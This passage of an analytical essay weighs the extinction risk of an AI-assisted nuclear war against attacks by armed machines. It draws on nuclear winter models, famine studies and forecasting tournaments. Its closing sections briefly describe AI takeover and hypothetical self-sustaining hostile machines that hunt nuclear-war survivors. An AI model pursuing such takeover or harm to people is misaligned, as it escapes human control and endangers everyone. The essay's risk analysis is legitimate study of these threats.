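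The answer affects *p*, the chance of an all-out war. In the earlier invented example, nuclear use had a one-in-four chance of growing into an all-out exchange, and the total extinction risk was one in 10,000. Assuming that nobody could stop the war raises that one-in-four chance to certainty and the total risk to one in 2,500. AI could raise the true figure by confusing leaders and leaving them less time to decide, but nobody has good enough evidence to say by how much.

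## Would a nuclear war kill everyone?

The number of deaths in a nuclear war depends on how many warheads explode, what they hit, how much smoke the fires send up and whether the survivors can find food. None of these factors depends on whether AI helped to start the war. Together they determine *q* for the nuclear route, the chance that a war kills everyone if it happens.

### The arsenals

Nine states had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, roughly 130 more than a year earlier, and the rest were mostly retired and waiting to be dismantled. Militaries had deployed about 4,012, and 2,100 to 2,200 of those were on high alert on ballistic missiles, according to SIPRI's summary of the chapter.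 The United States and Russia own about 83 per cent of the stockpiled weapons (TRT World's *Nuclear warhead deployments on the rise*). China has 620 warheads, India 190 and Pakistan 170, according to Vision IAS's summary of the SIPRI yearbook (2026).

A nuclear war would probably not use every available warhead. A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, judged in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) that each side would more likely fire about half its weapons and keep the rest in reserve. The committee's largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, and its smaller ones have 400, 150 and one.

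Nuclear explosions alone could not kill everyone, even if every warhead in the world were used. If each warhead flattened 100 square kilometres, which is more than most of them could, and no two areas overlapped, together they would destroy about 1.2 million square kilometres. That is roughly the area of South Africa and less than 1 per cent of the world's land. The number of deaths would still be enormous, because more than half of humanity lives in towns and cities.

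### Blast, fallout and famine

In the abstract for CISAC's *Drell Lecture 2026* (2026) at Stanford University, Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist who helped develop the theory of nuclear winter, compares the ways a nuclear war could kill people. He writes that explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions, about ten times as many as fallout. Environmental damage and the breakdown of society could together kill ten times as many as the explosions, "approaching the population of the planet".

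Fallout is probably less dangerous than many people think, because its radiation fades quickly. A warhead that bursts near the ground, as it would over a missile silo, sucks up soil and makes it radioactive. The heavier particles come down within a day, mostly downwind of the target. The radiation from fallout drops by a factor of about ten for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. A level that is deadly after one hour falls to about a hundredth of that after two days and a thousandth after two weeks, so people who can stay in a cellar that long have a good chance of avoiding the worst of it.

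Finer fallout particles travel much farther. The University of Exeter's *Nuclear war at Ukraine–Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* describes a simulation in which even a small war spread fallout across much of the world. But fallout that travels this far is spread more thinly and has had time to decay, so each person receives a lower dose. It would cause cancers for decades but would not kill the whole population of a continent.

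Famine after a nuclear war can kill people even in countries that no warhead hits. For the war to cause human extinction, famine would almost certainly have to cause most of the deaths.

### From a burning city to a failed harvest

The heat from a nuclear explosion sets fire to buildings kilometres away, and the blast wave breaks gas pipes and starts more fires. In some conditions the fires merge into a firestorm, in which a single column of rising hot air pulls in wind from all sides and nearly everything combustible beneath it burns. Hiroshima had a firestorm. The fire in Nagasaki covered only about a quarter as much area, possibly because hills shielded part of the city and there was less to burn.

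How long the smoke lasts depends largely on how high it rises. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere in about a week. The stratosphere, which begins 7 to 20 kilometres up depending on latitude, has almost no rain, so smoke there can last for years. Black soot absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it, which makes the soot rise further. The National Academies committee points out that smoke from the Australian wildfires of 2019–20 rose this way from 14 kilometres to 30 in less than three months.

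Soot that stays in the stratosphere spreads around the world and blocks sunlight. Cooling would begin within weeks and be worst after two or three years, according to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, an overview written for a United Nations panel. *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) simulated 150 million tonnes of soot and found that the average surface temperature fell by more than 8°C. During the last ice age, the world was about 5°C cooler than now.

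Crops then fail because of cold, darkness and lack of rain. Exporting countries keep their food for their own people, so countries that depend on imports go hungry even if their own harvests are not too bad.

Researchers know some of these steps much better than others. The National Academies committee considers models of the climate fairly robust, while the fires at the start of the chain and the human response at the end are much less certain. The amount of soot that affects the climate is a product of four numbers:

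**soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel per square metre × share of fuel that becomes soot × share of soot that gets high enough**

Estimating how much soot would reach the stratosphere means multiplying four uncertain numbers. If each could be half or double the best guess, the result could be 16 times too high or too low. A 1990 study estimated that an all-out war between NATO and the Soviet bloc would produce 20 to 290 million tonnes of soot, before allowing for how much of it would reach the stratosphere. The Australian fires offer a rough check on that fraction. About a quarter of their smoke reached the stratosphere, but the uncertainty was almost as large as the estimate.

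### How many people would starve

The best-known famine estimate, which ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, comes from Lili Xia and colleagues in 2022. They ran a climate model with six different amounts of soot, used the resulting weather to model crops and fisheries, and calculated how much food each country would have in the second year after the war.

The results depend on what people do, so Xia's team had to make assumptions. For the headline figures, they assumed that people would eat all the stored food in the first year, international food trade would stop, and half the grain normally fed to animals would go to people instead. They also assumed that each country would keep as many people as possible alive on 1,911 calories a day and give the others nothing.

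| War | Warheads on cities | Soot, million tonnes | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
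| India–Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| US–Russia, with allies and China | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

A kiloton is the explosive power of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons. Some sources claim that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and one between the US and Russia more than 5 billion.

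Xia's team studied countries with a combined population of 6.7 billion in 2010. Even in the worst case, about 1.4 billion of those people still had food. If the explosions killed only people who would otherwise have had food, about a billion would be left. The study's figures therefore describe a catastrophe without precedent in human history, but one well short of extinction.

The wars in the table are also larger than today's arsenals make likely. India and Pakistan have about 360 warheads between them, so they could not fire 500, and most published estimates put their weapons' yields well below 100 kilotons. If they used half their warheads, the result would probably be nearer the top of the table than the bottom. In the US–Russia war, 4,400 warheads hit cities, which is more than all nuclear states now deploy and over twice the total in the National Academies' largest scenario. At the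 same rate of soot per warhead, 2,000 warheads would produce about 68 million tonnes of soot. This estimate is crude, and the amount would be higher if attackers hit the largest cities first or lower if they aimed mostly at silos and bases.

The number of deaths would depend as much on trade and sharing as on the weather. With 47 million tonnes of soot, the study found that the world could still grow enough for everyone if people ate all the crops normally fed to livestock, wasted no food at home and shared food equally between countries. The same harvest could therefore lead to 2.5 billion deaths from hunger or, in principle, none. Such cooperation is unlikely just after a nuclear war, but the number of deaths could fall anywhere between the two.

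With 150 million tonnes of soot, global food supplies fall by 77 per cent in the version shown in the table. Shared equally, the remaining food would give each person about 650 calories a day, far too little to live on. Some people survive in this scenario because food is shared unevenly. They live near farms that still produce, or belong to groups that can defend their stores, and as others die there is more food for each person left.

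The study leaves out adaptations that could improve the outcome, such as planting hardier crops, moving farms to warmer land and building greenhouses. It also leaves out problems that could make the outcome worse. It assumes that farmers do not run out of fuel and fertiliser, and its crop model ignores radioactive contamination, extra ultraviolet light, the loss of pollinators and the effect of a single killing frost.

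### Why Los Alamos found no nuclear winter

Many scientists dispute how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) modelled the smallest war in the table, in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton bombs. They simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rising plume instead of assuming how high the smoke would go. They work at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons.

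Their simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the 5 million that others had assumed. But nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where the weather removed it quickly. The cooling was much smaller than in earlier work, and no simulation produced a nuclear winter. When they instead put 5 million tonnes at a height of 9 to 13 kilometres, as other researchers had done, their climate model gave results similar to those of the other researchers. The two groups therefore agree fairly well on what high-altitude soot would do but disagree about whether soot would rise that high.

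Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, and his colleagues argued that the fire simulation had too little fuel and too much wind, left out the heat released when water vapour condenses in the smoke cloud, and stopped too soon. Reisner's team answered in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019). The team ran more simulations with different amounts of fuel, said the simulated winds were too light to prevent a firestorm, and defended the short run by arguing that the soot most likely to reach the upper atmosphere comes early. It agreed that condensation needed more research.

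This last gap is serious because later simulations show that heat from condensation can raise a plume by several kilometres, which may determine whether its soot lasts for a week or for years.

Reisner's team also accepted that the fire it simulated was not a firestorm, but argued that firestorms are unlikely in the dense concrete cities of India and Pakistan. This is plausible, and the smaller fire at Nagasaki shows that an atomic bomb does not always produce a firestorm. But an argument based on those cities is weak evidence about wooden American suburbs, oil refineries or warheads many times more powerful.

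*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman et al., 2020) used one set of models at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, to simulate fires with different amounts of fuel. With 10 kilograms of burning fuel per square metre of city, the soot quickly washed out and had no effect on average global temperature. With 160 kilograms per square metre and a hundred simultaneous fires like the great urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the Earth. The effect lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier studies.

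How long the soot stays up matters a great deal for famine, because people may survive two bad harvests but not ten. Mills and colleagues calculated that soot in the stratosphere would take 8.7 years to fall to 37 per cent of its original amount (*Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, 2014). In a more recent Canadian model, the soot above about 15 kilometres took roughly three and a half years to fall that far (Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, 2025). If each decline continued at the same rate, 32 per cent of the soot would be left after ten years in the first case and 6 per cent in the second.

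Cheung and colleagues also found that doubling the injected soot from 12 to 24 million tonnes more than doubled the peak amount above 15 kilometres, from 2 million to 5.2 million tonnes, because a thicker cloud absorbs more heat and more of it rises. Scaling up the result for a small war proportionally could therefore underestimate the effect of a large one. Their model became unstable above about 40 million tonnes, so they could not test the scenarios most relevant to extinction.

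### The state of the dispute

The National Academies committee did not take a side, concluding that nobody had done enough modelling to settle the question. It ran no models of its own and did not study fallout. It recommended that several groups run the same scenarios on different models, as climate scientists have long done for greenhouse gases. Its remarks weaken both sides' arguments. Some nuclear winter studies assume that the smoke is pure black soot, which rises very fast, but the Australian wildfire smoke behaved as if only about 2.5 per cent of it was black soot. Burning cities would make blacker smoke than burning forests, but probably not pure soot.

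In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, a critical account of the dispute published in Arms Control Today, Ross (2025) notes that scientists have tended to divide by employer since the 1980s. Those at universities and civilian government agencies mostly predict severe cooling, while those at weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. Ross argues that the laboratories have an interest in doubting it, since a first strike makes less sense if its smoke would starve the attacker. Scientists who favour disarmament can also have expectations that influence their work. These are good reasons to want independent checks, but they do not show whose estimates of smoke plume height are too low or too high.

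The United Nations may provide one of those checks. Its General Assembly voted in December 2024 to set up a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, and the secretary-general appointed 21 members. The last UN study of this kind came out in 1988 (United Nations, *Secretary-General Appoints independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*). The panel had a session scheduled in Geneva for September 2026. It has published no findings, and its report is due in 2027 (UNODA, *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*).

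Whether Reisner's team or Xia's team is right could change the expected death toll by billions, but it matters less for extinction. If Reisner's team is right, most people outside the target countries would survive. Even if Xia's team is right, about a billion people would still have food.

### Who would be left

The survivors would probably live mostly in the southern hemisphere. No nuclear-armed state is there, and the explosions are in the north in every scenario the National Academies committee drew up. Soot would cross the equator, and in the Canadian model it took about two years to spread roughly evenly between the hemispheres. But the south has more ocean, which holds a lot of heat, so its farmland would tend to cool less.

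Australia does best in Xia's results. Its wheat harvest grows or shrinks only slightly, because parts of the country are now hotter than is ideal for wheat. Wheat would supply nearly half of Australia's calories after trade stopped. The crop model uses spring wheat to represent all wheat, so the exact result is somewhat uncertain. New Zealand also suffers less than most countries. Together, the two countries have more than 30 million people, thousands of times as many as a species needs to survive.

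Australia and New Zealand would have serious problems. Australia imports most of its fuel, New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022, and neither makes all the machinery and medicine it uses. Xia's team expects refugees from hungrier countries. Australia also hosts American military bases that an enemy might attack. Even so, a country that lost its tractors, most of its hospitals and half its people would still be far from losing everyone.

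People on smaller islands might survive too. Wild-caught sea fish supply only about 0.5 per cent of the world's calories, but that share of the food people ate in 2010 would feed about 50 million people at 1,911 calories a day. Catches would shrink, because the growth of ocean plankton falls by 37 per cent in the worst scenario. Large fishing fleets also need diesel, but a few thousand islanders with small boats would not need a large fleet or most of the ocean.

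Stored food could also keep a small population alive for longer than a large one. The world usually holds more than 800 million tonnes of grain in reserve. An adult needs about 200 kilograms a year to get 1,911 calories a day, so this would feed 4 billion people for one year or 400 million for ten, with no harvests. Much of it would burn, spoil or be in the wrong country, and people would eat a lot of it before they realised how long it had to last. But survivors who controlled even a hundredth of it could feed 4 million people for ten years.

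Some foods need little or no sunlight. Mushrooms grow on wood, bacteria can turn natural gas into protein, and factories can make sugar from plant fibre. Seaweed grows quickly and tolerates cold water. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a research group that contributed to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, works on such foods. Most of them require factories, electricity and planning, which would be scarce after a nuclear war, and Xia's team doubts that people could produce enough by the second year. These foods could help a country that still functioned, such as New Zealand, much more than a ruined one.

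### How many people a recovery would need

A very small population has two problems, inbreeding and bad luck. Inbreeding depends on the number of people who have children. In a simple model, a population with *N* parents loses 1 ÷ (2*N*) of its genetic diversity each generation. Over ten generations, it loses about 10 per cent with 50 parents and about 1 per cent with 500. Since a community also includes children and older people, and families differ in size, 500 parents in the model might correspond to a community of a few thousand, which is consistent with the figure Vermeer used.

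Smaller groups can sometimes recover. In 1790 fewer than 30 people, mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* and the Polynesians with them, settled on Pitcairn Island in the Pacific. Within about ten years, murder, accidents and illness had left only one of the men alive, but by 1856 the island had nearly 200 inhabitants. Pitcairn had good weather and fertile soil, which survivors of a nuclear winter would lack at first. Many other small settlements have died out.

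Bad luck would be less likely to wipe out several groups of survivors than one. If ten isolated groups each had a one-in-two chance of dying out, and their fates were independent, the chance of all ten dying out would be about one in 1,000. Their fates would not be entirely independent, since the same cold and darkness would affect them all. But Iceland, Tasmania and the highlands of New Guinea have different climates, foods and neighbours, so one kind of failure would be unlikely to kill the survivors in all three places.

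Restoring industry would take far more people than continuing the species. A few thousand farmers could not make computer chips or antibiotics, and their descendants might live without them for centuries, which would be a terrible loss but not extinction.

### Slow collapse, and a second disaster

The strongest argument that a nuclear war would kill everyone is that, although many people would survive the first years, they would eventually die out. Modern farming depends on fuel, fertiliser, pesticides, spare parts and credit from other countries. NTI's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* argues that even a limited exchange could cause failures in water, power, trade and finance far from any explosion, and overwhelm governments when people need them most. Speakers at Pugwash's Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War (2026) also worried about these cascading effects,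 and about a loss of fish that would make failed harvests harder to replace.

Suppose that happened everywhere. Harvests in Australia and Argentina would fall for lack of fertiliser, even where the weather allowed crops to grow. People would fight over what was left, eat their seed and slaughter their breeding animals. Disease would spread among the hungry. As engineers, doctors and experienced farmers died, the survivors would lose the skills they needed to live with less. When the soot cleared, damage to the ozone layer would expose people and crops to more ultraviolet light. Le Page (2026), in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*, reports modelling in which such a war does as much damage to the layer as a larger US–Russia war, and Mills and colleagues (2014) put the ozone loss at 20 to 50 per cent over populated areas. The remaining scattered groups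 would then die out one after another.

Each step could happen in some places, and together they could make the death toll much higher than Xia's figures. But to cause extinction, the decline would have to continue for centuries. If 100 million people survived the first decade and their numbers halved every 25 years, it would take more than 400 years to get down to 1,000. By then the soot would have been gone for centuries, and the ozone layer would have had ample time to recover. Survivors of the first years would also have learned to farm without imported fuel, as nearly everyone did before 1800. Something would have to prevent recovery in every inhabited region for many generations, and the slow-collapse argument includes no explanation of what that would be.

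A second disaster could more plausibly kill the survivors, though a natural one seems unlikely to do so. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long humans and their closest ancestors have survived, that natural causes have less than a one in 870,000 chance of ending the species in any year. Over 1,000 years of recovery, the chance would be less than about one in 870. Those ancestors were few, scattered and poorly equipped, as the survivors might be, but they knew how to live without modern technology and did not have to cope with its remains.

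Human-made disasters, such as the release of a biological weapon, are harder to dismiss. If the war used half the world's warheads, about 6,000 would be left, and some governments might fight again over food or territory. Laboratories that store dangerous pathogens might lose power or guards. Refugees could then carry a disease to places the war had spared, where people would have no vaccines and little to eat.

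A nuclear war would also remove some dangers. Isolated communities with no air travel are harder to infect, and survivors who could not maintain a supply of electricity could hardly build new superweapons or a superintelligence. The most dangerous period would probably be the first few decades, when people still had the weapons of an industrial civilisation but had lost many of its defences.

ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes that nuclear war appears unlikely to cause extinction directly but would severely weaken people's ability to respond to other threats. Most specialists on extinction risk hold a similar view, and RAND's scenario work reached much the same conclusion about the war itself. The Lancet study of October 2026 does not really challenge this view. Benton (2026) explains in *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* that the study's 37 experts compared 17 threats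 by how many years of healthy life people could lose to each. On that measure, a war that killed 99 per cent of people would score almost as badly as one that killed everyone.

I think the specialists are right about the direct route, and the evidence for their view is fairly good. Even in the studies that predict the worst famine, a billion people still have food, and extinction would require nearly all of them to die in places with very different climates and resources. I would reconsider if much larger arsenals were aimed at cities, or if soot were proven to stay in the atmosphere for decades. We should be much less confident about the indirect route, because nobody has modelled a pandemic or a second war among the survivors of a nuclear winter.

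## What the estimates imply when the two routes are compared

If a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, the chance that it ends the species should be much smaller than the chance that it happens. Forecasters who have estimated both chances agree, and they think a catastrophe caused by AI would be more likely than a nuclear war to kill everyone. But they considered AI as a whole, so their estimates are of little use for judging the risk from killer robots or from a nuclear war that AI helped to start.

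### Ord and the 2022 tournament

The best-known estimates come from Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next 100 years at one in 1,000 from nuclear war and one in ten from AI whose goals conflict with ours. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction. The figures are one person's judgements, meant only to give the right order of magnitude. Each corresponds to *p* times *q*, so the nuclear figure does not show how likely Ord thought a nuclear war was.

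In a later talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord explains that the nuclear figure was low partly because there was no known scientific pathway from a war with current arsenals to extinction. He thinks the risk has since risen because of the war in Ukraine, a likely arms race and a collapse in funding for arms control work, but he gives no new number.

The Forecasting Research Institute separated catastrophe from extinction in a tournament it ran from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two, and 80 experts in various fields. They made forecasts, argued about them in teams and could then revise them. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. These were the median estimates for 2100, with the AI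 figures from a summary that Hadshar wrote with the institute:

| Group | Nuclear catastrophe | AI catastrophe | Nuclear extinction | AI extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 4% | 2.13% | 0.074% | 0.38% |
| Experts on that risk | 8% | 12% | 0.55% | 3% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill everyone. Dividing their extinction figures by their catastrophe figures gives a rough *q* of one in 54 for a nuclear catastrophe and one in six for an AI catastrophe. The experts' figures imply one in 15 and one in four. These are harder to interpret because the nuclear figures come from 13 nuclear specialists and the AI figures from about 30 AI specialists, and either group might have exaggerated or played down the danger it knew best.

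The ranking also depends on the date. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, at 0.001 per cent against 0.0001 per cent. For extinction by 2050, they considered AI the more likely cause, at 0.03 per cent against 0.01 per cent. They presumably expected dangerous AI to be decades away.

That expectation now looks doubtful. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the 38 questions with known answers. The superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts had given it 8.6 per cent. AI did reach that level by then. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who answered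 raised their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 per cent. The AI figures would therefore probably be higher if the institute repeated the tournament today.

The institute found no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and views about existential risk, so the most worried participants were not necessarily right. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either side's opinions, even though participants could earn money for persuading others.

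Participants disagreed about nuclear risk for two main reasons. First, some expected a nuclear winter after a war between India and Pakistan, while others doubted that even a global war would cause one. Second, they disagreed about how to use the historical record. Nobody has ever killed a tenth of humanity with nuclear weapons, so participants could start from a rate of zero, from the one or two hostile uses in 1945, or from a list of near misses. One team wrote that such choices could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more.

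### Newer estimates

Later studies are less useful for comparing extinction risks. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. Ten million people are only about 0.1 per cent of humanity, and the question did not cover extinction.

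The most recent figures on AI come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. The experts estimated the chance, by 2100, of an AI-related catastrophe that would kill more than 10 per cent of people within five years. The median estimate was 2 per cent if AI progressed slowly until 2030, remaining a capable assistant to human workers, and 10 per cent if it progressed rapidly, matching or surpassing the best people at mental and physical work. With rapid progress, the experts put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15 per cent.

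Those figures suggest that experts now see AI as a larger source of catastrophe than everything else combined, if AI progress is rapid. But some of them argued that AI was becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. They might well count a nuclear war as AI-related if a false report from an AI system had helped start it.

Combining estimates does not remove disagreement, and an average may represent neither side. In another Forecasting Research Institute project, 22 people who disagreed about AI tried to find out why. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent, 167 times lower.

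Nuclear forecasts can differ even more. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that in March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear explosion over London in the following month. Their estimates ranged from one in 5,000 to one in 20 billion.

### The missing breakdown by route

None of these studies gives a probability for armed robots or for a nuclear war started with AI's help. Evan Hubinger's estimate doesn't isolate either risk, since it covers every way that AI might kill everyone. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that the figure applies to the next ten years, which makes it far higher than the 1.1 per cent that the tournament's AI experts gave for extinction by 2050. Hubinger is mainly worried about superintelligence, so his figure probably has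 little to do with today's drones or with chatbots that write intelligence reports.

The tournament's two columns do not match the two routes either, because the AI column includes some nuclear wars and the nuclear column includes wars in which AI plays no part. Participants who explained their AI forecasts mentioned nuclear weapons alongside engineered diseases and tiny self-copying robots. One team imagined a military computer virus, trained to launch nuclear weapons, that decided to prove itself in a real situation. Another expected overconfident militaries to bring AI into strategic planning without understanding it. Armed drones received less attention. One team pointed out that "slaughterbots" could kill all the civilians in an area, but that existing explosives could too.

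MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study, comes closer to a breakdown by dividing AI risk into 24 categories, but one of them combines weapons with cyberattacks. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, an account of the same study, reports that 272 experts thought 18 of the 24 categories had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in the next five years. They defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, over 100 billion dollars in losses or intangible harm to civilisation. A very expensive cyberattack could meet this definition without killing anybody, so the study cannot help rank the two routes by extinction risk.

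Informal comparisons have a similar problem. Axios quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun as saying that AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". That may be true, but a nuclear holocaust could leave survivors. If doom means extinction, LeCun is comparing the probability of nuclear war (*p*) with the probability that an AI catastrophe happens and kills everyone (*p* times *q*).

How people are asked to express a probability can also change their answer. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed to a test in which members of the public gave estimates six orders of magnitude lower when they answered in odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages. An institute employee thought the effect would be weaker among the tournament's participants, who had more practice with probabilities or had already formed their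 views, but nobody had tested that.

### A worked comparison

Since there are no direct estimates, the best available method is to try a range of values and see which ones change the ranking of the two routes. The values below are illustrative, cover the period to 2100, and exclude an AI takeover.

The event on the nuclear route is an all-out war that would not have happened without AI. Suppose its chance is between 0.2 and 2 per cent. That would add modestly to the existing danger, since the tournament's medians for a nuclear catastrophe from any cause were 4 and 8 per cent. The event on the robot route is an attack by armed machines that kills at least a million people, whether the machines are following orders or acting against their owners. Suppose its chance is between 0.05 and 1 per cent.

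| | Nuclear war caused partly by AI | Attack by armed machines |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens | 0.2% to 2% | 0.05% to 1% |
| Chance that it then kills everyone | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 |
| **Extinction risk** | **1 in 5 million to 1 in 2,500** | **1 in 200 million to 1 in 10,000** |
| Chance that it then kills a tenth of humanity | 30% to 90% | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 |
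| **Risk of losing a tenth of humanity** | **1 in 1,700 to 1 in 56** | **1 in 20 million to 1 in 1,000** |

The top value of *q* for nuclear war is close to the superforecasters' one in 54. The bottom value reflects the evidence that about a billion people would still have food after even the worst modelled war. Armed machines get lower values because their numbers, range and upkeep limit them, though their top value allows for much better machines later in the century.

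The extinction ranges overlap a great deal. Nuclear escalation is the greater extinction risk when

**p(nuclear) ÷ p(machines) > q(machines) ÷ q(nuclear)**

Suppose the war has a 1 per cent chance of happening and the machine attack a 0.2 per cent chance. Machines then pose the greater extinction risk only if their attack is more than five times as likely as the war to kill everyone. If *q*, the chance of killing everyone, is one in 1,000 for both, the extinction risk is one in 100,000 from the war and one in 500,000 from machines. If survivors of a nuclear war would be much safer than this assumes, and *q* for the war is one in 10,000, its extinction risk falls to one in a million, half that from machines. A single disagreement about nuclear winter or the fate of the survivors could therefore reverse the ranking.

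If the value of each factor is drawn independently and uniformly from its range on a logarithmic scale, which gives equal weight to each tenfold step, machines come out as the more dangerous route in about 19 per cent of combinations. That share depends on the chosen ranges and is not the probability that machines are more dangerous. A lower range for *q* in a nuclear war would increase the share.

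The ranking is much more secure for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. If the chance of an AI-triggered nuclear war is again 1 per cent, and such a war has a 60 per cent chance of killing a tenth of humanity, the nuclear risk is 0.6 per cent. The risk from killer robots would be only 0.2 per cent even if every attack killed that many people, because the chance of an attack is itself 0.2 per cent. Across the full ranges, the order reverses in fewer than one in 10,000 combinations, and only when the estimates for nuclear war are near the bottom of their range and those for killer robots are near the top.

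This stability comes from the number of people the drones would have to kill. At Aguirre's rate, killing a tenth of humanity would take 1.7 billion small drones, more than Russia and Ukraine together would make in a century at the output they now claim. An all-out nuclear war and the famine after it could kill more people than that within a few years. Drone production could grow quickly, but someone would still have to use the drones on that scale.

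Including AI takeover would change the extinction ranking. Redwood Research estimates that a takeover would have a one-in-four chance of killing everyone. If so, even a one-in-625 chance of a takeover would match the highest nuclear figure in the table. People who think loss of control is at all likely therefore have little reason to rank nuclear escalation first for extinction, even if they expect a nuclear war sooner.

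### Machines after a nuclear war

A nuclear war followed by attacks from hostile machines could be deadlier than either disaster alone, because each would weaken people's protection against the other. The war would destroy the governments that could ground the machines, the armies that could shoot them down and the factories that make defences against them. It would also leave far fewer people for the machines to find.

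Killer robots would threaten the places where people could expect to outlast a nuclear winter. Survivors in New Zealand or on a Pacific island would have to farm and fish in the open. The machines would not need to find every person if they could burn crops, sink boats and keep groups from meeting or trading. A community that could survive several years of poor harvests might not survive them while also hiding from the machines.

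Killing the survivors would still take a long time. If 10 million people were left and machines halved their number every year, it would take 11 years to bring the population below 5,000, the tournament's threshold for extinction. A slow campaign might never reach that threshold. If 10 million people could otherwise increase by 1 per cent a year, the population would still grow if machines killed fewer than 100,000 a year.

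Machines left over from the war could not keep running that long without people to supply and repair them. Drones in storage might kill people for weeks or months, but nobody would replace them. The combined case therefore requires machines that can run their own mines, power stations and factories, and enough of those facilities must survive the war.

An AI that controlled such an industry would want to avoid a nuclear war, but people might start one anyway, perhaps by accident or in an attempt to stop the AI. Even then, the AI would need a motive to hunt down survivors who could no longer threaten it. Several tournament teams doubted it would have such a motive. One noted that two million people live in the Sahara, and another thought an AI seeking resources would be unlikely to search "every small island population and jungle village". ÓhÉigeartaigh, who takes combined disasters seriously,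 writes that total extinction "remains a very high bar" even for several threats together.

The combined case can matter even if it is unlikely, because it could make *q* much higher. In the earlier example, an AI-related nuclear war has a 1 per cent chance of happening and a one-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone by itself. If hostile, self-sustaining machines would kill all the survivors half the time, they would add more extinction risk than the war alone if there were better than a one-in-500 chance that they existed, survived the war and went after people. Today that chance is practically zero, but it may not stay that low for long if Cotra is right about self-sufficient AI. If Lee's later date is closer, the survivors of a war in the next few decades would face hunger, disease and violence from other survivors, but not machines that could outlast them.
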